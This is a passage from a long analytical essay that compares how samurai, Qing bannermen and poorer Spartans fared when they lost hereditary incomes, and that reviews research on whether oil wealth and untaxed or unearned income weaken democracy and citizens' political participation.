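At the end of 1873 the government offered samurai with small stipends a voluntary deal, and in 1874 it extended the offer to those with larger ones. A samurai who gave up a hereditary stipend got six years' worth of it at once, half in cash and half in government bonds. In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid entirely in bonds, with more generous terms for people with small stipends.

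| Yearly stipend | Value of the bond | Interest rate | Yearly interest as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5 to 7.5 years of stipend | 5% | 25–38% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 7.75 to 11 years | 6% | 47–66% |
| Less than 100 yen | 11.5 to 14 years | 7% | 81–98% |

The voluntary and compulsory conversions together cost about 210 million yen, nearly half of a year's national income.

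The great lords lost the largest share of their income but still had plenty of capital. Poorer samurai kept most of their nominal income, but it was not enough to live on. The average bond in the bottom row was worth about 415 yen and paid about 29 yen a year. By 1880 the price of rice had roughly doubled, so the interest bought about half as much rice. Many samurai had no business experience and lost their bonds in speculative ventures.

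### Why the Japanese state survived

Some samurai responded with four major revolts within a year. In the last and largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai fought under Saigō Takamori, a leader of the 1868 revolution. The government's army, which included many conscripts, defeated them within months.

Most samurai stayed out of the revolts. Yamada attributes this to what he calls "elite redeployment". The government found new positions for the samurai who had money or skills, because they were best able to lead a rebellion. These positions were in offices, schools and banks that the country needed, but not in the army. The government also broke the ties between samurai and their former lords. The rest of the samurai lost out, but they had few capable leaders left.

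About 30 percent of former samurai found work with the new state, and at first they held nearly 80 percent of its jobs. Others opened private schools, many of which the government later took over. Some samurai daughters worked in state silk factories. Until 1890 the government lent former samurai money to start businesses. In one survey of 342 projects funded by these loans, 46 percent made money, 19 percent lost money and the rest had mixed results. By one estimate, more than half of samurai households eventually had an income from government or business.

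The figures fit Yamada's account, but they don't prove that the jobs prevented a larger revolt. The rebels were also badly coordinated, because samurai had always belonged to separate local states, and the government had better weapons and more men. In 1877 the government also cut the land tax from 3 percent of the land's value to 2.5 percent, partly to stop landowners from siding with the rebels. If more than half of samurai households found an income, a large minority did not, and many of those became poor, as most Japanese people already were.

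Even so, samurai as a group did well out of the abolition of their class. Their children tended to do better at school than other children and had better chances of rising in society. Yamada quotes the historian Hiroki Ochiai's view that the same people kept succeeding under different rules.

### Sparta's shrinking citizen body

Each Spartan citizen lived on the produce of land that helots farmed for him, not on a stipend. He could not practise a trade, and he had to eat with other citizens in a common mess and bring it a fixed amount of food every month. Plutarch lists barley, wine, cheese and figs. A man who could no longer supply his contribution lost his citizenship.

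Figures from ancient authors suggest that the number of Spartan citizens then fell sharply. Herodotus put the number of Spartan men at about 8,000 in 480 BC. Xenophon counted 700 Spartan citizens at the battle of Leuctra in 371 BC, of whom about 400 died. Aristotle wrote a generation or so later that there were fewer than 1,000, although the land could have supported 30,000 infantry. Plutarch says that no more than 700 were left by the mid-third century BC, of whom perhaps 100 owned much land. None of these figures comes from a census, and the authors may not all have counted the same people, but the figures agree on the direction and rough scale of the decline.

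A fall from 8,000 to 1,000 citizens in about 110 years is a loss of almost 2 percent a year. There were fewer and fewer citizens for the same land, so dilution of the Qing kind can't explain the fall. A small number of them ended up with the land, as large estates grew through marriage and inheritance. Aristotle says that women owned nearly two-fifths of the country. A poor citizen with several sons might leave each of them too little land to pay the mess dues, which were the same for rich and poor. Heavy losses in war and a great earthquake in the 460s BC also contributed. Other Greek cities recovered from such losses, but Sparta had a rule that turned a family's temporary poverty into a lasting loss of status.

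Sparta let this happen even though it badly needed soldiers. The families who gained land did not suffer directly from the shortage of citizens. The city filled its ranks with freed helots, mercenaries and men from neighbouring towns who had no say in its government. Around 399 BC Cinadon, who was not a full citizen, plotted a rising. Xenophon reports that Cinadon took an acquaintance to the marketplace, pointed out about 40 full citizens, and described the more than 4,000 other people there as potential allies. The authorities caught him before he could act.

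After Leuctra, the Thebans invaded and freed the helots of Messenia, and Sparta lost a large part of its farmland. Aristotle thought Sparta had been safe while it was at war and declined once it won an empire, because its training had not taught citizens how to use leisure. Sparta's rule abroad was brutal and brief, but his explanation leaves out a problem he described elsewhere, that the city was running out of citizens. Better education would not have helped men who lost their citizenship because they could not contribute their share of barley.

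In the third century BC, two Spartan kings tried to reverse the decline by cancelling debts and redistributing land. Wealthy opponents had Agis IV killed. Cleomenes III later seized power and raised the number of citizens to about 4,000, but a foreign army defeated him in 222 BC and his reforms did not last.

### What each group could withhold

The groups differed in what the authorities stood to lose by cutting them off.

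| Group | What it could still withhold | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| Han bannermen, from 1754 | Very little, because Manchus and Mongols could fill their posts | Discharge and freedom to work |
| Other bannermen, 1911–12 | The peaceful surrender of their garrisons | A few months' pay in most cities, and shrinking payments until 1924 in Beijing |
| Samurai, 1876 | Experience in running local government, and the loyalty of armed men | Bonds, loans and, for many, a job |
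| Poorer Spartans | Their own service in the army, but not their neighbours' | Loss of citizenship |

Being useful in war clearly helped bannermen and samurai get and keep their incomes. The Qing began to pay bannermen well when it needed them to conquer and hold China, and made cuts after it had found others to fight for it. Meiji leaders abolished the samurai's stipends three years after they had started to recruit soldiers from the whole population.

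But usefulness does not explain the timing very well. The banners had declined as a fighting force long before 1911, yet the Qing still paid them because the dynasty identified with them. Poorer Spartans were useful until the end, but this did not save them because a single family could not bargain for all the others. A group's service gives its members leverage only if they can threaten to withhold it together. Samurai found this difficult, which is partly why the revolts of 1876 and 1877 failed.

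Weapons did not guarantee an income either, and the threat of violence probably helped these groups more than fighting did. Bannermen who fought to the end in 1911 lost their stipends sooner than those who negotiated. The samurai who did best had mostly accepted the new government, although the revolts and the fear of more may have encouraged it to keep lending money to former samurai.

### Losing an income and losing everything else

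What happened to people who lost their stipends depended heavily on any skills, contacts and property they still had. Samurai could read, keep accounts and run a district, and they knew other people who could. Most urban bannermen had no trade because the state had forbidden them to practise one. Some of those who were literate or had modern military training did much better. In the 1920s about three-quarters of Beijing's 10,000 policemen came from banner families, and other bannermen worked as secretaries for foreign legations.

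The comparison is not quite fair to the bannermen, because some of the difference between the two groups comes from the circumstances in which they lost their stipends rather than from their skills. Samurai lost theirs under a government that was hiring and was run by former samurai, while bannermen lost theirs in a bankrupt country, under rulers who had spent years calling them foreign parasites.

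The settlers at Shuangcheng were also bannermen, but they had swapped a stipend for land. Chen found that the advantage this gave them over their neighbours outlasted the dynasty by many years, even though the new government no longer protected their privileges. Some families lost their land, but land was harder to take away than a stipend, because the government would have had to evict people rather than just stop paying them.

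Samurai bonds were also property, but they lost much of their value within a few years, and many owners soon had none left. Samurai families avoided ruin mostly because they could do jobs that a modernising state needed done. If machines had been able to keep the state's records and teach in its schools, most of these families would have had only their bonds.

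## Whether a state that lives on oil can ignore its citizens

Bannermen and samurai lived on money that the state had taken from farmers. A government with enough oil can pay its people without taxing anyone at home, and political scientists have argued since the 1970s that this lets it rule without much regard for what they want. The evidence partly supports this argument. Since about 1980, dictatorships with a lot of oil have been much less likely to become democracies than dictatorships without it. Researchers still dispute whether oil is the reason, and the evidence that oil destroys existing democracies or makes people poorer is weaker.

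### How oil money is supposed to keep people quiet

Economists in the early twentieth century used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, where it meant a state that receives large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Most of the essay was about Iran's economy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, recounts that Mahdavy ended with a short remark that a government that can grow without taxing its citizens doesn't depend on them, and has money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

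In 1987 Hazem Beblawi made the definition of a rentier state stricter. The rent must come from foreigners and go straight to the state, and only a few people can work to produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. This definition fits oil income but not coffee income, because coffee takes many growers, who are paid before the government is. In the same year Giacomo Luciani contrasted states funded by taxing what their people produce with "allocation states", whose main job is to hand money out. Writers on the subject summed up the theory by reversing the American Revolution's slogan to "no representation without taxation".

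Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, turned these ideas and two decades of case studies into a series of steps that could be tested:

- Oil revenue lets a government keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. In England and France, by contrast, demands for representation grew partly out of kings' attempts to raise taxes.
- The government spends heavily on patronage and services, which makes people less inclined to press for change.
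- It uses its money to stop independent groups from forming, such as a business class or civic associations that might demand political rights.
- It pays for soldiers and police to deal with anyone who is still dissatisfied.

Ross added an explanation that doesn't require the government to do anything. In most countries that grow rich, people become better educated and move into specialised jobs, which makes them better at organising and gives them skills to bargain with. Oil can make a country rich without these changes.

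Some specialists on the Middle East disputed this account. John Waterbury objected that heavy taxation in the region had often provoked revolts but not demands for democracy. Specialists also disagreed about governments' motives. Kiren Chaudhry thought that governments in the 1970s had deliberately destroyed independent institutions, while Ruth First, writing about Libya, thought that the state's own business ventures had simply left little room for a separate business class.

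Iran itself soon showed that oil money doesn't make a ruler safe. The shah had plenty and spent much of it on the military, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that he fell because he "did not rule through, or in alliance with, any independent social class". He could pay people to stay quiet, but he had few allies with reasons of their own to defend him.

The revolution also helps explain why governments like those of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend so much on citizens whose taxes they don't need. Those citizens can still revolt, which gives their rulers a reason to buy their acquiescence.

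### What a tax strike would cost

The first step of the theory is simple arithmetic. If taxes supply a share s of the government's revenue, and the people who pay a fraction w of those taxes stop paying, the government loses s × w of its revenue.

Suppose a tenth of taxpayers, who pay about an average amount of tax, go on strike. A state that gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxpayers would lose 8 percent of its revenue and have to cut services or borrow, while a state that gets 5 percent from them would lose half a percent. If the second state gets the other 95 percent from oil, a 1 percent fall in the oil price would cost it nearly twice as much as the strike. Even if every taxpayer joined, it would lose only 5 percent of its revenue.

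By these figures, the first government would gain from ending the strike if its concessions cost less than roughly 8 percent of its revenue. The second would gain only if they cost less than about half a percent, so it has little reason to negotiate.

This arithmetic covers only taxes. People can also withhold their labour, and an oil state's income depends heavily on a small number of workers. Strikes by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 almost halted exports, which hurt the shah far more than a tax strike could have. But most citizens of an oil state don't work on the oil fields.

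The government's independence from its citizens also lasts only as long as the money does. If the oil price halves, the second state loses almost half its revenue and may have to ask its people for more money. Jordan, which lived partly on foreign aid, had a similar problem in the 1980s, when both aid and money sent home by Jordanians abroad fell. According to a study by Laurie Brand, pressure for political representation grew.

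### Comparing 113 countries

The early studies mostly described Middle Eastern countries that had been autocratic since independence. These studies could show how a government used its oil money, but not whether the country would have been more democratic without it.

To find out, Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He gave each a democracy score from 0 to 10, based on a widely used index called Polity, which measures how openly countries choose their leaders, how freely people compete for power and what limits the leader faces. He then tested whether countries that relied more on oil exports had lower scores five years later than countries with similar incomes, past scores and shares of Muslims. (He also allowed for membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.)

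Fuel exports as large as those of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, at about 45 percent of national income, lowered the score by roughly 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, as Beblawi's definition implies. Oil lowered the score more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 a year, a new field producing $10 billion of oil annually would reduce the score by 0.93 points within five years. At an average income of $8,000, the same field would reduce it by only 0.16.

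Ross's tests of the individual steps were less convincing. If oil hinders democracy by keeping taxes low, its apparent effect should shrink once taxes are taken into account. It shrank by 17 percent. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and allowing for military spending by 6 percent. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. These measures were crude, but they left most of oil's effect unexplained. (Experiments on whether paying tax makes people keep a closer eye on officials test the first step more directly.)

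The bigger problem is that countries with oil may have other things in common. Saudi Arabia differs from Portugal in its history, neighbours and ruling family as well as its oil. A statistical comparison can allow only for differences that somebody has measured. When Ross allowed for whatever was peculiar to the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil shrank by about 60 percent but remained statistically significant. He also reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

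Ross's measure of oil was another weakness, as he explained in a later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2013). The United States produces more oil per person than Nigeria, but Nigeria exports more because Americans burn their own. Measuring exports as a share of the economy therefore makes poor countries look richer in oil than they are, and something else about being poor could be keeping them undemocratic. Many later studies use the value of oil produced per person instead.

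### Following each country through time

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that researchers should test a theory about what oil does to a country by tracking the same country as its oil income grows, rather than by comparing different countries. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), an early draft of their influential 2011 article, they objected that the usual method treats Venezuela as a country that could have developed like Denmark if it hadn't found oil. They thought Colombia was a fairer comparison, because it and Venezuela had been a single country until 1830 and oil never became nearly as important to Colombia's economy.

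In the draft, Haber and Menaldo conclude that oil and minerals have no general effect on democracy in either direction. For the published article, they used data going back to 1800 and looked closely at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. They judged that resource wealth might have held back democracy in only eight of them. In 19, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

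This method removes the influence of anything about a country that stays the same, such as its location or colonial past, but not of things that change at the same time as oil income. It can also mislead if oil had a different effect in 1930 than in 1990.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that tracking an oil state by itself can't show how it would have developed without oil. Suppose its democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100 after an oil boom, while similar countries without oil go from 30 to 60 over the same years. Oil may then have kept its score 20 points lower than it would otherwise have been. The real pattern from the late 1970s was similar, though less neat, with oil states becoming somewhat more democratic and other countries much more so.

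Haber and Menaldo had partly anticipated this objection by also comparing oil states with neighbours that had no oil. Andersen and Ross reran four versions of that test, allowing oil's effect to change after 1980. In all four the effect became more negative, and in three the change was statistically significant.

They had good reason to expect a change around then. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s a handful of Western companies kept most of the rent from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Rentier state theory is about governments that live on rent, so data from before they received much of it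 can't refute the theory.

The difference is visible without any complicated statistics. The table shows the chance of a country becoming democratic in a given year.

| Oil produced per person | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 a year | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| More than $100 a year | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| More than $500 a year | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether a dictatorship became democratic. Afterwards, dictatorships with little oil became democratic at more than twice their earlier rate, while oil producers saw no such increase. At the later rates, a dictatorship with little oil would have had about a 56 percent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, compared with 29 percent for an oil producer and 15 percent for one with more than $500 of oil per person.

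Andersen and Ross say they can't prove that the change happened because governments captured the rents. Oil prices also soared in the 1970s, and a wave of democratisation in the 1980s and 1990s created more opportunity for oil states to fall behind other countries. Each could have contributed to the pattern. A dictatorship with oil is less likely to democratise, but they estimate that oil accounts for about 4.5 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-rich autocracies after 1984, so most of the political change in these countries has other causes.

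### Missing figures and pooled studies

Some of the disagreement may come from gaps in the data. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics than democracies, and most researchers drop any observation with a missing figure. Ross's 2001 study, for example, could use only 2,183 of 3,752 possible yearly observations. Lall points out in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate* that this leaves too many democracies in the sample.

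Lall instead filled each gap with several plausible values, estimated from the available figures, then ran the analysis on each completed set of data and combined the results. Lall applied this method to seven earlier studies, which weakened Ross's original result and contradicted Haber and Menaldo's. The new results mostly supported Andersen and Ross's view that oil has hindered democracy only since governments took over the industry. It is encouraging that the same correction brought such different studies closer together. But the method works well only if the available figures are a good guide to the missing ones, and a secretive government may be withholding the figures that would show how it is unusual.

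Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and similarly found that oil was associated with less democracy. The link was nontrivial, but it varied by region and by countries' institutions. Pooling reduces the influence of any one odd result, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the studies share. According to Lall, 27 of the 29 studies dealt with missing data mainly by dropping incomplete observations.

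Researchers still disagree about whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and, like Haber and Menaldo, found no robust long-run effect. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), in *Revisiting the oil and democracy nexus*, studied 95 developing countries from 1932 to 2014 and found a harmful effect overall, but it varied by region and depended on the rule of law. In some groups of countries, high oil production per person was associated with more democracy.

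### Whether the pattern is really about the Gulf

Smith and Waldner think researchers have mistaken something particular to Middle Eastern history for a general law of politics. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. Most in Africa made some progress towards democracy and then stalled or went backwards, and those in Southeast Asia are split. Indonesia and Mexico, which had a lot of oil and long-standing authoritarian governments, both became democracies around the end of the twentieth century.

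According to Smith and Waldner, any oil curse is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, the small monarchies on the eastern shore are misleading evidence, because researchers see only the states that survived. Many small principalities around the world were absorbed by larger neighbours. Oil, and the foreign protection it attracted, may have helped a few in the Gulf remain separate countries. If so, they appear in the data as several oil-rich autocracies, while similar places without oil don't appear at all. When Smith and Waldner correct for this survivorship bias, they no longer find that oil hinders democracy.

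This is a good reason not to count Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates as four independent pieces of evidence. They share a coast, a history of British protection and a tradition of family rule, though Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of its history as an oil state. But they also have some of the highest oil incomes per citizen in the world, so discounting them removes the countries where the effect should be strongest if the theory is right. Ross's 2013 review also lists countries outside the Middle East that had a lot of oil and had made no transition to democracy by 2006, including Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Russia.

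Natural experiments would be the best way to settle the question, but those that researchers have found give conflicting answers. In *Refining the Oil Curse*, Yu-Ming Liou and Paul Musgrave studied several countries that suddenly became dependent on oil because of the 1973 oil embargo. They compared each one with a weighted average of other countries, chosen to resemble it before the embargo. According to Bergougui and Murshed's summary, the study found little evidence that oil systematically prevents democracy. The comparison is careful, but it covers only a few countries, and anything else that happened to one of them after 1973 could distort that country's result.

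Traviss Cassidy instead predicted oil production from geology, which rulers don't control, so the predictions should be free of their influence. Across 172 countries between 1966 and 2008, more oil led to less democracy. Kevin Tsui, who studied the timing and size of oil discoveries, also found that big ones reduced the prospects for democracy for decades. These studies make it unlikely that oil and autocracy are linked simply because autocratic governments pump more oil. They don't fully answer Smith and Waldner, though, because much of the most favourable rock is under the Gulf.

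The small Gulf monarchies come closest to having a whole citizenry that lives on unearned income. If they are autocratic mainly because of how they became states, we can learn less from them about how such an income affects people's political voice.

### Keeping autocrats in power

Haber and Menaldo point out that the "resource curse" is several claims, each of which needs its own comparison. Testing whether oil props up a dictatorship requires knowing what similar dictatorships did without it. If the claim is that oil destroys a democracy, one can start by looking at the same country before it had oil.

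The claim that oil helps existing autocracies survive has the best support. It fits the transition rates since 1980, the geological evidence and most of the re-estimated studies. Other research has found that individual dictators with more oil also stay in office longer. Oil has probably helped autocracies survive since the 1970s, but how much it has helped outside the Gulf is quite uncertain.

It is less clear how oil helps autocrats stay in power. Research reviewed by Ross in 2013 found that autocracies with more non-tax revenue spend more on social programmes, which fits the idea that rulers use the money to prevent unrest. Ross also considers a simpler explanation, that oil makes power more valuable, so rulers try harder to keep it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because in both the ruler spends money to stay in office.

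### Destroying democracies

Whether oil destroys democracies is much less certain. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it helps bring them down in Africa or in poorer countries generally. Lall's corrected data suggest that oil has made democracies more fragile since about 1980. But few democracies outside the rich world have much oil, so a handful of cases can decide the result.

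Cases like Venezuela are hard to interpret. The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl argued in 1987 that oil was the most important influence on the conditions that allowed democracy to replace military rule there. Elected governments then ruled for decades, funded partly by oil. Venezuela later became an autocracy while still living on oil, so it can be cited both for and against the claim that oil weakens democracy. Norway has stayed firmly democratic, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

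Oil may also weaken political competition without ending democracy. In American states, income from oil and coal has been associated with lower taxes and larger winning margins for governors. Studies in Brazil and Argentina find that local politicians stay in office longer when their governments receive windfalls. Voters may simply like low taxes and good services, and a popular governor isn't obviously a problem for democracy, but politicians can get credit for money that nobody had to raise.

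### Making citizens poorer

The claim that oil makes people poorer is the weakest of the three as a general rule. Its best-known support is a 1995 paper by Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner, who found that countries heavily dependent on natural-resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. But slow growth doesn't necessarily make a country poorer. If its income triples in a boom and then stagnates for twenty years, it is still much richer than it was before the boom.

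Later research mostly finds that the effect of oil money depends on the country, particularly on whether its institutions were honest before the money arrived. A boom generally raises incomes if officials and well-connected groups can't seize the money, but may leave the country poorer if they can.

Income also complicates the argument about democracy, because richer countries tend to be more democratic. Michael Herb estimated how poor oil states would have been without their oil and how democratic countries at that income usually are. He found that the income from oil roughly cancelled out its harm to democracy. Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad used a different method and found that the harm was larger. Even if Herb is right, people would benefit little from the extra income if their government keeps it. By one estimate in Ross's 2013 review, at least 8 percent of oil and gas rents in autocracies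 end up in private accounts in tax havens.

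## Whether people who live on unearned income stay politically active

Rentier state theorists assume that people who pay no taxes will ask little of their government. Experiments partly support this, mostly for taxes that people notice paying. But getting money without working for it doesn't seem to make people politically passive. Lottery winners vote about as much as they would have without winning, and American pensioners, many of whom depend heavily on the government, are among the country's most politically active citizens.

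### The first tax collectors in Kananga

In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, tried for the first time to collect property tax from ordinary residents. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel, 2020) compared those neighbourhoods with the rest.

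The collectors went from door to door, wrote a tax number on the wall of each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and almost nobody did. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 percent to 11.6 percent.

The government also held town hall meetings about taxes and spending, and put a box downtown where people could leave anonymous evaluations of its work. About 16 percent of people in the unvisited neighbourhoods came to a meeting or left an evaluation, and the figure was about five percentage points higher in the visited ones. Taking part cost the average participant roughly a day's household income in time and transport. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

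Weigel considered three reasons why a tax might have this effect. Residents who had paid took part no more than those who hadn't, which counts against the first reason, that people who pay feel entitled to something in return.

Another possibility is that the campaign convinced people that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so more worth talking to. People in the visited neighbourhoods came to believe that the province raised more money and lost less of it to theft. The campaign also had a larger effect in places that had seen little of the state before. But households that collectors visited several times took part no more than those they visited once.

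Weigel thinks the evidence fits bargaining best. Registered residents who hadn't yet paid could offer to pay in return for something, and most comments at the meetings were demands of this kind. One person complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?" Bargaining can't be the whole explanation, though, because some people took part after they had paid, when they could no longer threaten to refuse.

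If Weigel is right about bargaining, the tax gave residents some leverage, which they used to gain a say in politics. People who owe no tax would lack that leverage, but they might care just as much about how they are governed.

The experiment compared people whom the state taxed with people whom it had always ignored, so it can't show what would happen if a government stopped taxing citizens who had voted and complained for decades. In 2006 Uganda abolished the Graduated Tax, which all adult men had to pay. Many local observers believe that people then demanded less of their government, but nobody has measured the change.

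### Why the same theft might hurt more

Ugandan men could go to jail for not paying the Graduated Tax, so they could not bargain over it. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, offers an explanation that works even when people have no choice about paying. It relies on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain.

Suppose a government has 10 coins per citizen to spend on services, and officials steal 4 of them. If the money came from oil, each citizen gets 6 coins' worth of free services and misses out on another 4. If it came from a tax of 10 coins, each citizen gets 6 coins' worth of services back and ends up 4 coins worse off. Someone who minds a loss twice as much as they enjoy a gain will mind the theft of 4 coins of tax money as much as missing out on 8 coins of oil money.

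In Martin's model, people punish a government when the harm they feel outweighs the time and risk of acting. If the time and risk of a protest are equivalent to 6 coins for this citizen, they will protest about the stolen tax but not about the stolen oil money. They will tolerate a government that spends at least 4 of its 10 coins of oil money on services, but they will insist on at least 7 if they paid the 10 coins themselves.

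Martin used laboratory games in Uganda to test whether taxing people makes them more willing to punish a leader. One player, the leader, decided how to use a group fund, and another, the citizen, could pay to punish the leader for the decision. Citizens were about 12 percent more willing to punish when the fund came from a tax on them than when it was a windfall. In the groups with the most experience of paying taxes, they were 30 percent more willing.

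Events in Uganda in 2012 seemed to follow the same pattern. Investigators found that almost $20 million of foreign aid had vanished from the prime minister's office, and the news coverage mentioned no protests about it. In the town of Lira, however, market traders who paid fees for their stalls dumped rubbish in front of city hall because the city had stopped collecting it, and collections quickly resumed. The contrast is not entirely fair, because the rubbish was driving away customers and would have angered the traders even if they had paid no fees.

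What counts as a loss depends on what people think of as theirs. In Martin's games, citizens started with some money and lost part of it to the tax. Somebody who has received a monthly payment for ten years may well think of that as theirs too, and react to a cut much as a taxpayer reacts to theft. Martin's games didn't test this, but if it is true, people who live on transfers have their own reason to watch the government.

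### Taxes that people don't notice

Other experiments have found weaker effects. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Java whose government is funded mostly by transfers from the central government. Some paid a simulated tax and heard how much of the district's budget came from taxes, while others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. The taxed group was keener to monitor how the government used its money and more likely to withdraw support from the politician in charge, but hardly any more willing to take action, such as sending a postcard as part of a campaign. The windfall group disliked waste just as much once they heard about it.

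(Researchers who later reran Paler's analysis reproduced seven of the eight results they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.)

De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Taxation without representation?*, gave people in Ghana and Uganda the chance to sign a petition or donate money in support of scrutinising how the government spent its revenue. About half did so, whether the revenue came from taxes, oil or aid. The source also made no difference among richer people, better-educated people or those who paid taxes. The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), suggests that people in these countries may feel that all public money belongs to them. Another possible reason is that they pay much of their tax without noticing, as part of the price of what they buy.

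de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, tested the idea about hidden taxes with more games in Uganda. A direct tax and a tax on purchases both made players readier to pay to punish a leader, as long as the two taxes were equally visible. When the researchers made the tax on purchases harder to see, it had much less effect. They argue that a sales tax may provoke protests when it is new, as one did in Ghana, but that people soon come to see the higher price as the normal one.

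Only 7.5 percent of the Ugandans in their survey said they paid income tax. The share is higher in rich countries, but about 44 percent of Americans and 43 percent of Britons paid none in the years cited. Many of these people paid other direct taxes, such as American payroll taxes. So a large minority in two long-established democracies can still vote even though they have no income tax to withhold from the government.

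If a sense of ownership is what matters, a government or a campaign group might be able to create it without a tax, though this seems to be harder with windfalls. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining money, Alvarado (2024) found it easier to change people's sense of ownership over tax revenue than over mining revenue. But people who barely knew they paid taxes didn't feel much ownership of tax revenue either.

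A visible tax probably makes people somewhat more demanding, but most of the experiments measured small acts, such as signing a petition or giving up a few coins in a game. These experiments are far from showing that people would stop defending their political rights if nobody taxed them.

### Whether lottery winners still vote

In most democracies, richer people vote more. Money itself may make people more politically active, in which case a generous unearned income should raise turnout. Or richer people may vote more because of other things they tend to have, such as more education.

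In *Pocketbook Politics*, Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024) matched electoral rolls to more than 400,000 players in the Swedish lotteries described earlier. Winning $100,000 changed turnout in national elections by a tenth of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about half a point. It had no clear effect on turnout in European elections, in which only about half of Swedes vote, or on whether winners ran for office. Nor did it affect whether their children voted as adults. Yet turnout in national elections rises from about 65 percent among the poorest Swedes to about 95 percent among the richest, so most of that gap must come from something other than money.

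*The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) did find an effect among Norwegians who had won more than 100,000 kroner, or about $10,000. Those who won within about two years before an election were 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote in it, and this increase came largely from winners aged 66 and over. Earlier wins made no clear difference. The typical prize was worth about 60 percent of a typical year's income. Norwegians whose regular income is higher by that much are 9 to 13 points more likely to vote, so here too money explains only a small part of the gap.

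The two studies may not conflict. Sweden has digitised only some of its electoral rolls, so Brännlund and colleagues often had to measure turnout many years after a win. Somebody who won in 1997, for example, counts as a voter if they voted in 2010. The researchers would therefore mostly miss a boost that lasted only two years. The Norwegian result is also a little less certain, because the records don't show who was playing the lottery in a given year, and Geys and Sørensen had to infer it from earlier wins.

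These studies can't show how people would behave if they had no job and paid no tax, but they make it unlikely that unearned money by itself discourages people from voting.

### What winners want from government

Money may do more to change what people vote for. Sweden abolished its taxes on wealth, inheritance and residential property between 2005 and 2008, and politicians still argue about whether to bring them back. In the survey that also asked winners about their happiness, people who had won more were more hostile to all three taxes. A $100,000 prize shifted attitudes by only about 0.04 standard deviations, but the effect seems to have been more than twice as large soon after a win. It may have faded because winners gradually spent the money and had less left to tax. Under the old wealth tax, someone who had just won $100,000 would have owed up to about $800 a year on it.

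Winning the lottery had no clear effect on opinions about redistribution, privatisation, immigration or the environment. Winners were slightly more likely to support a right-wing party, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and the result could be due to chance. Winners also didn't come to believe that success comes from hard work and, if anything, gave more credit to luck.

Older studies found similar results. In a 2006 study of about 340 American lottery winners, Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that winners were unusually hostile to estate taxes. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, followed British people from year to year. Among those who had not supported the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18 percent of people who had won more than £500 switched to the party, compared with 13 percent of people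 without a win.

The British study's estimate seems far too large. Five hundred pounds hardly changes anybody's stake in tax policy, and the study included only 541 wins of that size or more. Brännlund and colleagues estimate that its effects are orders of magnitude larger than the difference in views between richer and poorer people. The British survey also didn't record how many tickets people bought. Powdthavee and Oswald partly addressed this by comparing each person with themselves in other years, but I trust the Swedish figures more.

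The Swedish results suggest that people who receive unearned wealth stay about as politically active as before and become a little more protective of that wealth. This protectiveness could matter if some people lived on dividends from their own property while others lived on transfers funded by taxes on that property.

### A thousand dollars a month from a charity

A lottery prize is usually a lump sum, and most winners weren't poor to begin with. In an American experiment, by contrast, non-profit organisations gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024) reports that the larger payments had no effect on whether people voted or otherwise took part in politics. Most of their political opinions didn't change either, though there was some evidence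 that recipients came to see work as more important.

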